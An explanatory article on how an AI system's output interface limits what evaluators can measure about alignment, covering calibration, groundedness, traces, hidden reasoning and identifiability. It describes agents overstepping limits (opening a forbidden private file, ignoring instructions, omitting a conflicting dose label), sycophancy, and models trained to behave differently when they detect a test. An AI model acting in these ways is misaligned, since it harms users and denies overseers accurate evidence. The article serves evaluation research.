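# How an AI system's output interface limits which alignment properties can be measured

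## What does an AI system's output interface show an evaluator?

An AI system's output interface is everything an evaluator receives from the system for one request. The narrowest interface returns only free text, which is ordinary prose with no machine-readable fields. A wider interface may add such fields, a log of what the system did, or the probabilities it assigned to the words it produced.

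AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend. Evaluators in this field want to know whether a system's answers are right, but they also want to measure alignment properties, such as whether the system is honest, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, whether it follows instructions and whether it stays within its permissions. Some interfaces show very little, which matters because an evaluator has to infer these properties from what the interface shows.

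### One answer through three interfaces

Take an invented case. A hospital is testing a research assistant, which is a language model (a system that generates text) connected to a search tool. The hospital has instructed it to rely only on the hospital's own drug guide and to leave patient records alone. A pharmacist asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. The same reply could reach the evaluator in any of these forms:

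- (a) One sentence: "The maximum is 4 grams in 24 hours."
- (b) That sentence, a confidence value of 0.9, and a passage cited from the drug guide: "Adults: no more than 4 g in any 24 hours."
- (c) All of the above, plus the assistant's steps in order. It searched the drug guide and opened the paracetamol page. It searched the public web and opened a manufacturer's label that gives 3 grams as the limit. It opened one patient's record. Then it wrote the answer.

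With (a), the evaluator can compare the dose with a reference answer and, if the hospital had also asked for short replies, check the reply's length. The evaluator can check little else. The sentence contains no hedge, but the evaluator can't tell from one sentence whether that reflects high confidence or the model's usual style.

The cited passage in (b) is something the evaluator can check on the spot, by opening the guide, finding the words and deciding whether they support the sentence. This is a test of groundedness: whether the sources that the system had or consulted support its claim. The 0.9 is a different sort of evidence, because on its own it is nearly worthless. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In symbols, a system is calibrated if

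P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

for every value of p it uses. A single correct answer at 0.9 is compatible with almost any record. But suppose the assistant attaches 0.9 to each of 200 answers about doses. If 180 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If 140 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. So the confidence field only starts to pay off when the evaluator has it for item after item.

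Version (c) would change the grade. The dose still matches the guide and the citation still supports it, so an evaluator with (b) would give full marks. An evaluator with (c) can see that the assistant broke both of the hospital's instructions, and also that it came across a lower limit and left it out. (Whether that omission is dishonest is arguable. A label written for people buying tablets in a shop may not bear on a hospital's limit. But nobody holding (a) or (b) would know that there was anything to argue about.)

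An agent is a system that acts through tools. The list of steps in (c) is a trace, the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results during a task. An output envelope is a structured record that contains the answer and evidence about it. Both (b) and (c) could arrive as envelopes, but (a) could not. The harness is the software that runs a system on test items, records what happens and computes the scores.

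### Who controls which part

The model generates both the sentence and the 0.9 as text, in the same way. The 0.9 is a verbalized confidence, which is a probability of being right that the model gives in words or numbers. Nothing in the generation process forces this number to match any quantity inside the model. The same is true of a citation that the model generates itself. An evaluator can check these self-reports against external facts, but they are more like claims than measurements.

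The harness can log tool calls as they happen, without relying on the model's account of them. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a security test for agents built on this principle. Its environment records the agent's steps and events in the surrounding computer system, and its scoring uses the whole record instead of the reply text. An agent may avoid harm without recognizing an attack, or recognize the attack and still cause damage, and a score based on the final reply doesn't distinguish such cases.

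A harness can only log what passes through it. If the hospital's own software runs the search tool, the harness sees every query and result. If the model's provider runs the search on its own servers, the harness gets only what the provider sends back. *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's Responses interface, describes a record that includes the search queries, the address of each page the model opened, the patterns it looked for within a page, and web citations tied to exact character positions in the answer. Some other data is returned only if the request asks for it by name, including the list of sources behind a web search, the passages that a file search found, and the output of code that OpenAI ran for the model. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model on the same question and get records with different amounts of detail because one of them didn't request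 the optional data.

The provider also controls access to token probabilities and reasoning text, which exist whether or not anyone outside sees them. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is the intermediate text that many models write before the answer.

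GPT-OSS is a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Its reasoning is ordinary text between special markers, as the blog post *what is reasoning* explains. Once the model has produced the marker, a parser in the surrounding software routes that text into a separate stream. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can read all of the text and the token probabilities, while an evaluator of a closed model sees only what the provider's software passes on.

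Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for interfaces of this kind, makes token probabilities and reasoning optional. The evaluator must explicitly request token probabilities to receive them. The matching option for reasoning returns an encrypted copy, which the evaluator can't read. The evaluator's software can send that copy back on a later turn so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning.

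### What providers return: reasoning text

Access to reasoning text has narrowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, with the full version in an encrypted field, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, which covers the Claude models Amazon resells.

By 2025, providers commonly withheld their models' reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offering summaries instead, partly because outsiders could use the full text to copy a model's behavior. The paper includes one reply from OpenAI's o4-mini to a problem about a ship's speed. The provider billed 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 (89%) were reasoning that the customer never saw. The reply's field for token probabilities is also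 empty, but the printed record doesn't include the request, so the customer may not have asked for them.

The providers' documentation from November 2026 shows the same pattern and is stricter in places. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. On recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, even the summary is off by default, so the reply contains a reasoning block with no readable text, plus the encrypted copy. An evaluator who switches the summary on gets an account of the reasoning written by a different model from the one under test. Asking the tested model to set out its internal reasoning in its answer is not dependable either, since several current Claude models may refuse. The empty block still shows that some reasoning took place, because the reply has no block when the model skips reasoning on an easy request.

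OpenAI, in its guide to reasoning models, likewise doesn't expose the raw text. It supplies a summary on request, and it reports how many reasoning tokens the model used. In the drug-dose case, an evaluator might learn that the assistant spent 900 tokens before answering, and still have no way to tell whether any of them concerned the 3-gram label. (How much the full text would be worth as evidence is a separate question, since a model's written reasoning need not match what drives its answer.)

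### What providers return: token probabilities

Evaluators may be able to use token probabilities to measure confidence when a system states none, so it matters whether the interface returns them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether untrusted text in an agent's context affects which action it chooses. The main measure requires the probability that the model assigns to an action the researchers specify, such as sending an email to a given address, whether or not the model would have generated that action itself. Closed interfaces don't provide this. At best, they return probabilities for the text the model generated, so the main experiments used open-weight models.

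For closed models, the researchers fell back on a weaker test. They asked the model whether the context supported the proposed action, and compared log P(yes) with log P(no) at the first token of the reply. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both fairly old by then, returned usable probabilities. The other closed endpoints they tried either rejected the request or answered without them. This is weak evidence about the market as a whole, because it was a side check through one access route and the paper doesn't name the endpoints that failed.

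It also seems a little too pessimistic given what developers reported that spring. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and all four returned probabilities for the tokens they generated. Another participant's working requests had reasoning switched off. Requests for two or more candidate tokens per position worked on GPT-5.1 but produced server errors on the other three, although GPT-5.4 later accepted a request for 20. In a second thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported that the probabilities were missing when structured output, a setting that forces the reply into a fixed format, was on. The developer wanted a classification label in a clean field along with its probability, which is roughly what an output envelope is for. These are reports from individual users, and some of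 the faults may have been temporary.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for token probabilities unless they have set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two return no token probabilities. According to OpenAI's reasoning guide, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none", so they presumably don't return token probabilities either. An evaluator who wants probabilities from this family has to use a model that accepts "none" and turn its reasoning off. Most people will not use the model that way, and its calibration may be different with reasoning on.

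Interfaces that return token probabilities do so only for the most likely tokens. OpenAI returns at most 20 candidates per position and notes that there may be fewer. This limit has almost no effect on simple verdicts. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open-weight models judge answers to mathematics problems with a yes or a no. They scored each answer by the probability of "yes" as a share of the total for "yes" and "no". Recomputing the scores from only the top 20 tokens changed their ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by less than 0.0001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in all six comparisons. Both verdicts were missing from the top 20 in at most 7 of 4,883 cases. However, Liao and colleagues lost five GPT-4o-mini results in this way, all under one of their three prompt wordings, so the wording of the question has some effect.

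The cap restricts an evaluator more when the answer is longer than one word. Suppose the pharmacist's evaluator wants to know how much probability the model gave to 3 grams when it wrote 4. If "3" is among the 20 candidates at that position, the interface reports its probability. If the alternative is a whole sentence, such as a warning that the limit is lower for people with liver disease, the evaluator can see at most the probability of its first token. The probability of each later token depends on the earlier tokens of the warning, which the model never wrote.

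## When is a property unmeasurable, and when is it only harder to measure?

When an interface leaves out part of the output, an evaluator can still measure a property only if it affects the output that remains. If the drug-dose assistant gives no confidence value, the evaluator can ask it the same question fifty times and see how often the answer changes. But the evaluator can't tell from those answers whether the assistant opened a patient's record, because it can open the record without changing its answer.

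### The condition for a single run

Let b be the full record of a run, meaning everything the system read, did and wrote. Let g(b) be the part that the interface shows, and let p(b) be the value of the property that the evaluator wants to know. The property is identifiable through g, which means that the evaluator's observations fix its value, if

g(b) = g(b′) implies p(b) = p(b′)

for every pair of possible records b and b′. If two records look the same and differ in the property, any grader who is right about one of them is wrong about the other.

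Suppose a company is testing an agent that books train tickets. The agent can open files on the employee's computer, and the company has told it to leave one file, marked private, alone. To keep things simple, suppose that only four runs are possible:

| Run | What the agent did | Read the private file? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched one site, booked | No | "Done" |
| 2 | Searched two sites, booked | No | "Done" |
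| 3 | Searched one site, took a card number from the private file, booked | Yes | "Done" |
| 4 | Opened the private file, made no use of it, searched one site, booked | Yes | "Done" |

An evaluator who sees only the reply can't tell these four runs apart, and two of them break the rule, so the property is not identifiable from the reply. Suppose the interface also returns the number of tool calls. Run 1 has two and the others have three, so a count of two shows that the agent followed the rule, but a count of three is consistent with either following or breaking it. A list of the files the agent opened would show whether it broke the rule in each of the four runs, even without the rest of the trace.

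Computer scientists who study secrecy have long used this condition, but their aim is to keep properties hidden. In *Quantifying Opacity*, Bérard, Mullins and Sassolas (2013) group a system's runs into classes that look alike to an outside observer. A property is opaque if no class consists only of runs that have it, so the observer can never be sure that it holds. It is symmetrically opaque if the observer can never be sure either way. If the evaluator sees only "Done", the file read is symmetrically opaque. With the tool-call count, it is opaque but not symmetrically so, because the evaluator can sometimes rule out the file read but can never confirm it.

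Designers who want to protect a secret aim for opacity, which *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) describes as the requirement that an outsider never determine with certainty whether the system is in a secret state. An evaluator is in the outsider's position. So are engineers looking for faults, and *A General Language-Based Framework for Specifying and Verifying Notions of Opacity* (2021) uses the same mathematics to address whether an observer can detect a fault.

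Identifiability requires certainty, but evidence can be useful without being conclusive. Bérard and colleagues give the example of a server that beeps. If 99% of beeps follow one particular action, a listener who hears a beep can guess the action with confidence, even though the action is still opaque in the strict sense. It is therefore useful to ask how much information an output carries about a property, as well as whether it identifies the property.

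### Discarding output cannot add information

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. The data-processing inequality is a standard theorem about it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give it as I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where t is any function. Writing B for the record of a randomly chosen run and P for the property's value in that run, this becomes

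I(g(B); P) ≤ I(B; P).

The interface can't show more information about the property than the full record contains. If the four booking runs are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the agent read the file. The full record removes all of it, the tool-call count removes about 0.31 bits, and "Done" removes none.

The inequality covers any later processing of the output. Suppose the company has a second model read "Done" and rate the agent's respect for privacy from 1 to 10. The rating may reflect the second model's assumptions about booking agents in general, but it can't contain any information about this run that wasn't already in "Done". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) likewise argues that relabeling, aggregating or reformatting raw safety-test results can't make them stronger evidence.

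Evaluators themselves discard information when they write up results. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number that were more harmful than the refusal. If one such response was enough for a prompt to be counted, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20. The rate per response is arguably the one that matters, because users receive responses, but readers can't calculate it from the card.

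A related theorem, by the statistician David Blackwell, concerns decisions. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets it out, if one observation is a garbled version of another, then anyone who reasons correctly from the fuller one can do at least as well, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever their mistakes cost. An evaluator therefore can't find a scoring rule under which an ideal grader would do better with less. (This assumes that the system behaves the same under both interfaces. A request for more output may change what the system does, and the theorem doesn't cover that.)

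Graders have limited time, though. Xu and colleagues point out that an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. For that reader, decryption creates usable information, in apparent violation of the data processing inequality. Long traces pose a milder version of the same problem. A 40,000-line trace may include the line where the agent opened the private file, but a reviewer with ten minutes could learn more from a short list of opened files. That is a good reason to add summaries, as long as the software makes them from the full record and somebody keeps the record.

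### Ways around a narrow interface

The evaluator can change both the number of runs and the view of each run, and the simplest change is to run the system again. Repetition helps when the property affects the output at least some of the time, because the remaining uncertainty is then due to chance. In the drug-dose example, 180 right answers out of 200 give the assistant's accuracy at that confidence level to within about 4 percentage points, and more answers would narrow the range. In the booking example, the evaluator learns no more from a thousand runs that all end in "Done" than from one.

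Some properties can't be judged from a single run because they concern how runs compare. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) uses the established name for these, hyperproperties. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) ranks a class of them by how many runs an observer must examine together, starting with ordinary properties, which need one.

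Measuring sycophancy, the tendency to fit answers to the user's apparent beliefs, takes at least two answers. An assistant that agrees with a user about a tax rule may be applying the rule or deferring to the user. The evaluator can detect deference by asking again with only the user's stated opinion changed and checking whether the answer shifts. Free text is enough for this test, but the evaluator needs many such pairs because models vary from run to run. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) adds that the pairs should include cases in which agreement is predictably wrong, because an average preference score can't separate sycophancy from helpfulness if raters reward agreement.

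Some comparisons also can't be settled by any finite number of runs. One example is the claim that for every request an assistant refuses, there is some rewording it would accept. A thousand failed rewordings of a request don't disprove this, since the next one might work, and success on every request tested so far doesn't prove it for the rest. Chalupa and colleagues show that specifying the comparison cases can make some problems of this kind tractable. The monitor then searches a set it can construct instead of waiting for the system to produce the missing case.

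Other ways around the interface's limits use evidence from outside the system. Checking the drug dose takes a reference answer, however much of the run the interface shows, because whether the dose is right is a medical fact. For the booking agent, the useful outside evidence is in the environment, where the employee's computer may keep its own log of opened files. If it doesn't, the company could put a made-up loyalty-card number in the private file and watch for it in the bookings. That would catch an agent that copied the number, but it would miss run 4, in which the agent opened the file and used nothing from it.

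### What each property needs

Properties therefore differ in what an evaluator needs beyond a single free-text reply. Some are visible in one reply, some emerge across repeated or paired queries, some need an outside check, and some cannot be recovered from any number of replies. The table lists the minimum evidence that is normally enough.

| Property | With free text alone | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
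| Refusal | Directly visible | The reply |
| Sycophancy | Recoverable with more queries | Replies to many pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stated view |
| Factual accuracy | Recoverable with outside checks | The reply and a trusted reference |
| Calibration | Partly recoverable, with many queries and outside checks, if variation between answers can stand in for confidence | A confidence value and a verdict on correctness for each of many answers |
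| Groundedness | Recoverable with outside checks if the evaluator knows the sources | The claim and the text of the sources that the system had or consulted |
| Permission violations | Not recoverable, unless the reply gives the violation away | The permissions and a record of actions from the harness or the environment |
| Intent | Not recoverable | No sufficient evidence known; varied tests and internal measurements can narrow the possibilities |

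These categories are less clearly separated than they appear in the table. A refusal is visible only as text, and an agent can write "I can't do that" after doing it. Groundedness is easy to check when the evaluator supplied a single document, but much harder when the system chose its own sources from the web.

Intent is last because even a complete trace doesn't establish it. Suppose the trace shows that the booking agent broke the rule by opening the private file. It might have misread the instruction, obeyed a malicious message on a ticket site, or put finishing the task above the rule, and we still wouldn't know which. Santos-Grueiro similarly holds that behavioral tests directly measure refusal patterns and adherence to explicit constraints, but in general don't reveal why a system behaves as it does.

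Evaluators don't always collect the evidence that would help. For *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders recorded what each of eleven benchmarks scores. None of the benchmarks gave credit for output that helps a user check the answer, such as a signal of uncertainty or a citation. The researchers picked benchmarks that bear on alignment claims, so this isn't a survey of the field, but the set includes well-known ones such as TruthfulQA and Chatbot Arena.

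### When a clean result is empty

Suppose the company tests its booking agent once and finds nothing wrong. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely the test was to expose a faulty agent. Let d be the probability that a faulty agent's fault would have shown, and assume that a sound agent always looks clean. The clean result then favors soundness by a factor of

P(clean | sound) / P(clean | faulty) = 1 / (1 − d).

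A clean run multiplies the odds that the agent is sound by 1/(1 − d), which is 10 for d = 0.9. If the company began by thinking there was an 80% chance that the agent was sound, which is odds of 4 to 1, it should now put the odds at 40 to 1, or about 98%. For d = 0.5 the factor is 2. For d = 0 it is 1, so the company should still be at 80%. An evaluator who sees only "Done" has d = 0 for file reads. Repeating the test doesn't help this evaluator, because n independent clean runs multiply the odds by 1/(1 − d) to the power n, which is still 1 when d = 0.

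Kaur works with a more general version in which acceptable systems can also fail a test. Let q₁ be the probability that a testing procedure draws harmful output from a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. Then n independent clean results favor the acceptable model by

[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]ⁿ.

A red-team campaign (an organized attempt to make a model misbehave) with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 yields a factor of 9 from one clean result. If both probabilities are 0.9, the factor is 1, because the attackers are equally likely to succeed against either sort of model, so their failure doesn't indicate which sort they faced. Kaur concludes that attack success rate, the figure usually emphasized, is the wrong one to report because it gives q₁ without q₀.

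Kaur's broader purpose is to defend safety benchmarks against the charge that they are nearly worthless. The benchmark AdvBench has 520 harmful requests. If a model produces no harmful output in response, and the requests count as independent trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its harm rate on requests of that kind is below 0.57%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output, an evaluator needs 299 prompts if the model's harm rate is 1%, about 3,000 if it is 0.1%, and about 300,000 if it is 0.001%. By this calculation, current benchmarks are large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare catastrophic ones. In practice they are weaker than their size suggests, because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates.

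Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% and finds that observing no harms in 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as observing exactly one. Both results are evidence for the lower rate, because about five harms would be expected at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. Observing no harms is the stronger evidence of the two, but since both point in the same direction, the 1.4 figure doesn't mean that a run with no harms could outweigh an observed harm.

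These figures also assume that the scorer sees a harm when it happens. Suppose the booking agent's interface exposes one violation in ten, at random. Then 520 clean runs give an upper bound of 5.7% on the violation rate, ten times the 0.57% that an evaluator with full visibility could report. If the interface exposes no violations, 520 clean runs are compatible with a violation on every run.

The company can find out with a positive control, a test on a system built to have the fault. It could build a version of the agent that always reads the private file and run it through the same harness. If the harness detects no fault in that version, the detection rate d is zero, and the company knows this before spending anything on the real test. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but that almost none publish the resulting detection rate. The control's detection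 rate will be too high, though, if the real system behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

### A limit that complete records do not remove

Santos-Grueiro generalizes that weakness, arguing that no finite test of behavior can distinguish an aligned system from other systems that would act the same way during the test. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability. The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the evaluator observes behavior in a limited set of situations. Second, some candidate systems can behave differently depending on a cue that tends to accompany testing, such as a standard safety preamble. Third, at least two candidates behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

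The conclusion follows almost immediately. Two such systems produce every possible set of test results with the same probability, so no scoring rule can tell them apart better than by guessing. The last assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility, so its importance depends on whether real systems meet its assumptions.

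One of the paper's two constructed examples is a simulated grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. During testing, visible guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are scarce. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, which is no real difference. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed in 0.024% of episodes and the second in 48%.

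For the second example, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output a label meaning "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and one meaning "comply" when they announced deployment. The model did this perfectly on new prompts. But when the announcements were reworded, it gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and about two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. Santos-Grueiro argues that because about 1,500 ordinary training examples were enough, one can't count on training to favor simpler, unconditional behavior. This conclusion seems premature, because the experiment shows only that training can produce conditional behavior when the examples require it. It doesn't measure how often such behavior arises without those examples.

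Santos-Grueiro's theorem holds even when the evaluator has full traces of every interaction, so the limit it describes does not come from a narrow interface. The booking agent's file read is a fact about b that g leaves out, so a wider g can include it. Whether the agent would open the file next month, when nobody is testing it, is not a fact about b, so widening g would not reveal it. If an evaluator received only "Done", the interface is the reason they don't know what happened during the test, and the developer can fix that by providing complete traces.

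A milder gap between behavior in tests and behavior in use can arise without a cue. Vishwarupe and colleagues write deployed behavior as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software around it and C is the setting. They imagine two hospital systems that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, and the other makes the model ask about medications and allergies before it answers. A test of the model alone can't distinguish the two systems. In their experiment with three leading models and 180 transcripts, one prompt meant to make answers easier to check took one model to the top of the scale and had no effect on another. So an evaluator can't predict a product's behavior by testing the model and then adding a standard correction for the software.

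### How far the general limit reaches in practice

The argument about cues matters because models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use and asked them which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three closed model families the newest model did best. These scores show that models can often recognize tests when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

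Some models mention being tested without being prompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

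Tests that look more like real use would help, and Santos-Grueiro's paper includes a bound on how much. If the cue carries I bits of information about whether the system is in a test, the probability of any given action can differ between testing and use by at most √(2I). At 0.02 bits, the difference is at most 20 percentage points, and at zero bits, the behavior must be the same on average.

Rare situations are a problem even for a system that isn't reacting to tests as such. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Let a trigger such as snow have probability ε in each test and δ in use, let L be the extra expected harm when it occurs, and let m be the number of tests. If the evaluator draws tests at random and a safe and an unsafe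 system differ only when the trigger occurs, then in the worst case the average error in the estimated risk is at least

(δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

With ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.5, L = 1 and 1,000 tests, this bound is about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once. The bound for evaluators who choose each test based on earlier results is far weaker. It has ε in place of δ, because in that construction the trigger is as rare in use as in testing. An evaluator who suspects that snow is a problem can also test in snow.

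Santos-Grueiro and Srivastava both consider giving evaluators access to the model's internals. Santos-Grueiro suggests adding internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, to the record of each test, since two systems that act alike may still compute differently. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that today's interpretability tools are good enough for guarantees. Srivastava calculates how many samples an evaluator would need with a probe that reads the trigger from the model's internals. That calculation assumes the probe's accuracy is known, and it gives the evaluator data from real use, which the evaluators limited to outputs don't have. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the extra data rather than the probe.

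## How can confidence be measured when a system states none?

Suppose the drug-dose assistant replies "The maximum is 4 grams in 24 hours" and gives no confidence value. The evaluator can ask it for a number, read the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, or repeat the question many times and count how often it gives the same dose. Researchers call all three results "confidence", but each measures something different, and the values often conflict.

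### What each signal needs

An evaluator can measure verbalized confidence through any interface that returns text, by asking for a probability in the prompt and reading the number, if there is one, from the reply. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked GPT-4.1 mini to rate its own answers and could extract a value for 39 of 50 graduate-level science questions but only 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore reports the share of replies with a readable value alongside the calibration score.

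Token probability requires an interface that returns it, which rules out many closed models. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator reads the probability of the chosen letter. A longer answer has one probability per token, and a common way to combine them is the geometric mean,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T),

which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. The result still describes a particular wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. These are the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them.

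Agreement among repeated answers avoids that problem by grouping replies by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues sample several replies to one question, use a second model to reduce each to a short answer, and take the share of replies in the largest group of matching answers as the confidence. If the assistant gives 4 grams in 45 of 50 replies, its agreement is 0.9. This method needs only free text, but small samples give rough estimates. When the true share is one half, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) puts the standard error at 0.157 for eight samples and 0.050 for 100.

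Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared the costs of estimating confidence when a model sorts text into categories. Reading the token probability cost no more than getting a bare label, asking the model for a confidence number cost 1.7 times as much, and drawing four samples cost four times as much.

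| Signal | Interface needed | Extra cost | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Text | A longer prompt and reply | How sure the system tells users it is |
| Token probability | Text and token probabilities | Almost none | How likely the model was to produce this wording after this prompt |
| Agreement | Text from many runs | A full run for every sample | How stable the answer is |

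To turn any of these into a claim about how often the system is right, the evaluator also needs an answer key.

### Scoring 100 answers

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

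where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It gives 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. Then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09.

AUROC instead measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The assistant has 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones, which make 2,139 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 720 pairs and the two tie in 1,059, so the AUROC is about 0.58.

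A system can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has zero ECE. If the assistant attached its overall accuracy of 69% to all 100 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores wouldn't help the pharmacist decide which answers to check.

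The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), partly combines the two. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) favors it over ECE in one respect, because a system can minimize it only by giving the true probabilities. Lower scores are better. The assistant's original, overconfident values score 0.222, a flat 69% scores 0.214, and corrected values of 75% and 60%, which are both calibrated and informative, score 0.209.

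Without the confidence values, the accuracy is still 69%, but the ECE can't be calculated, because the formula needs those values to sort the answers into bins and to give each bin a confidence. The same 100 answers are compatible with an ECE of 0 (69% confidence every time) and an ECE of 1 (no confidence in any right answer and full confidence in every wrong one). An evaluator could assign 100% confidence to every answer and get an ECE of 0.31, but that figure would come from the evaluator's rule and wouldn't measure the assistant's calibration.

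Repeated sampling would make expected calibration error (ECE) computable again, but it would measure the calibration of the agreement among the assistant's sampled answers. That agreement can be stable and well calibrated even when the system tells users that it is 95% sure of everything.

### Stated confidence clusters on a few numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of the questions where it did.

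When a model's stated confidences cluster on a few values, there are few places to set a threshold. In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B stated only eight distinct confidence values across an entire sentiment dataset, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers left a set that was 97.9% accurate. An operator who wanted 98% accuracy had to discard 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between. Merdjanovska and colleagues then weighted each digit of the stated number by its token probability, which produced hundreds of distinct values and reduced the share discarded to 28.1%. This method needs token probabilities, so it can't be used through an interface that returns only text.

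Changing the scale helps a little. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers better than one from 0 to 100. But when they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' confidence values stayed near the top. Training doesn't easily fix this either. Wang and colleagues report that when Qwen3-8B was rewarded for calibrated confidence during reinforcement learning, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model produces, and the model seldom produced low ones. Training it first on targets spread across the whole scale improved both measures.

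Stated confidence also depends on how the evaluator asks for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three prompt formats and set a correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating stated confidence as a stable property. No pair of formats reached that minimum, and one pair had a correlation of −0.07. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, and the ratings added up to more than 100% on average, although the probabilities of mutually exclusive options cannot total more than 100%.

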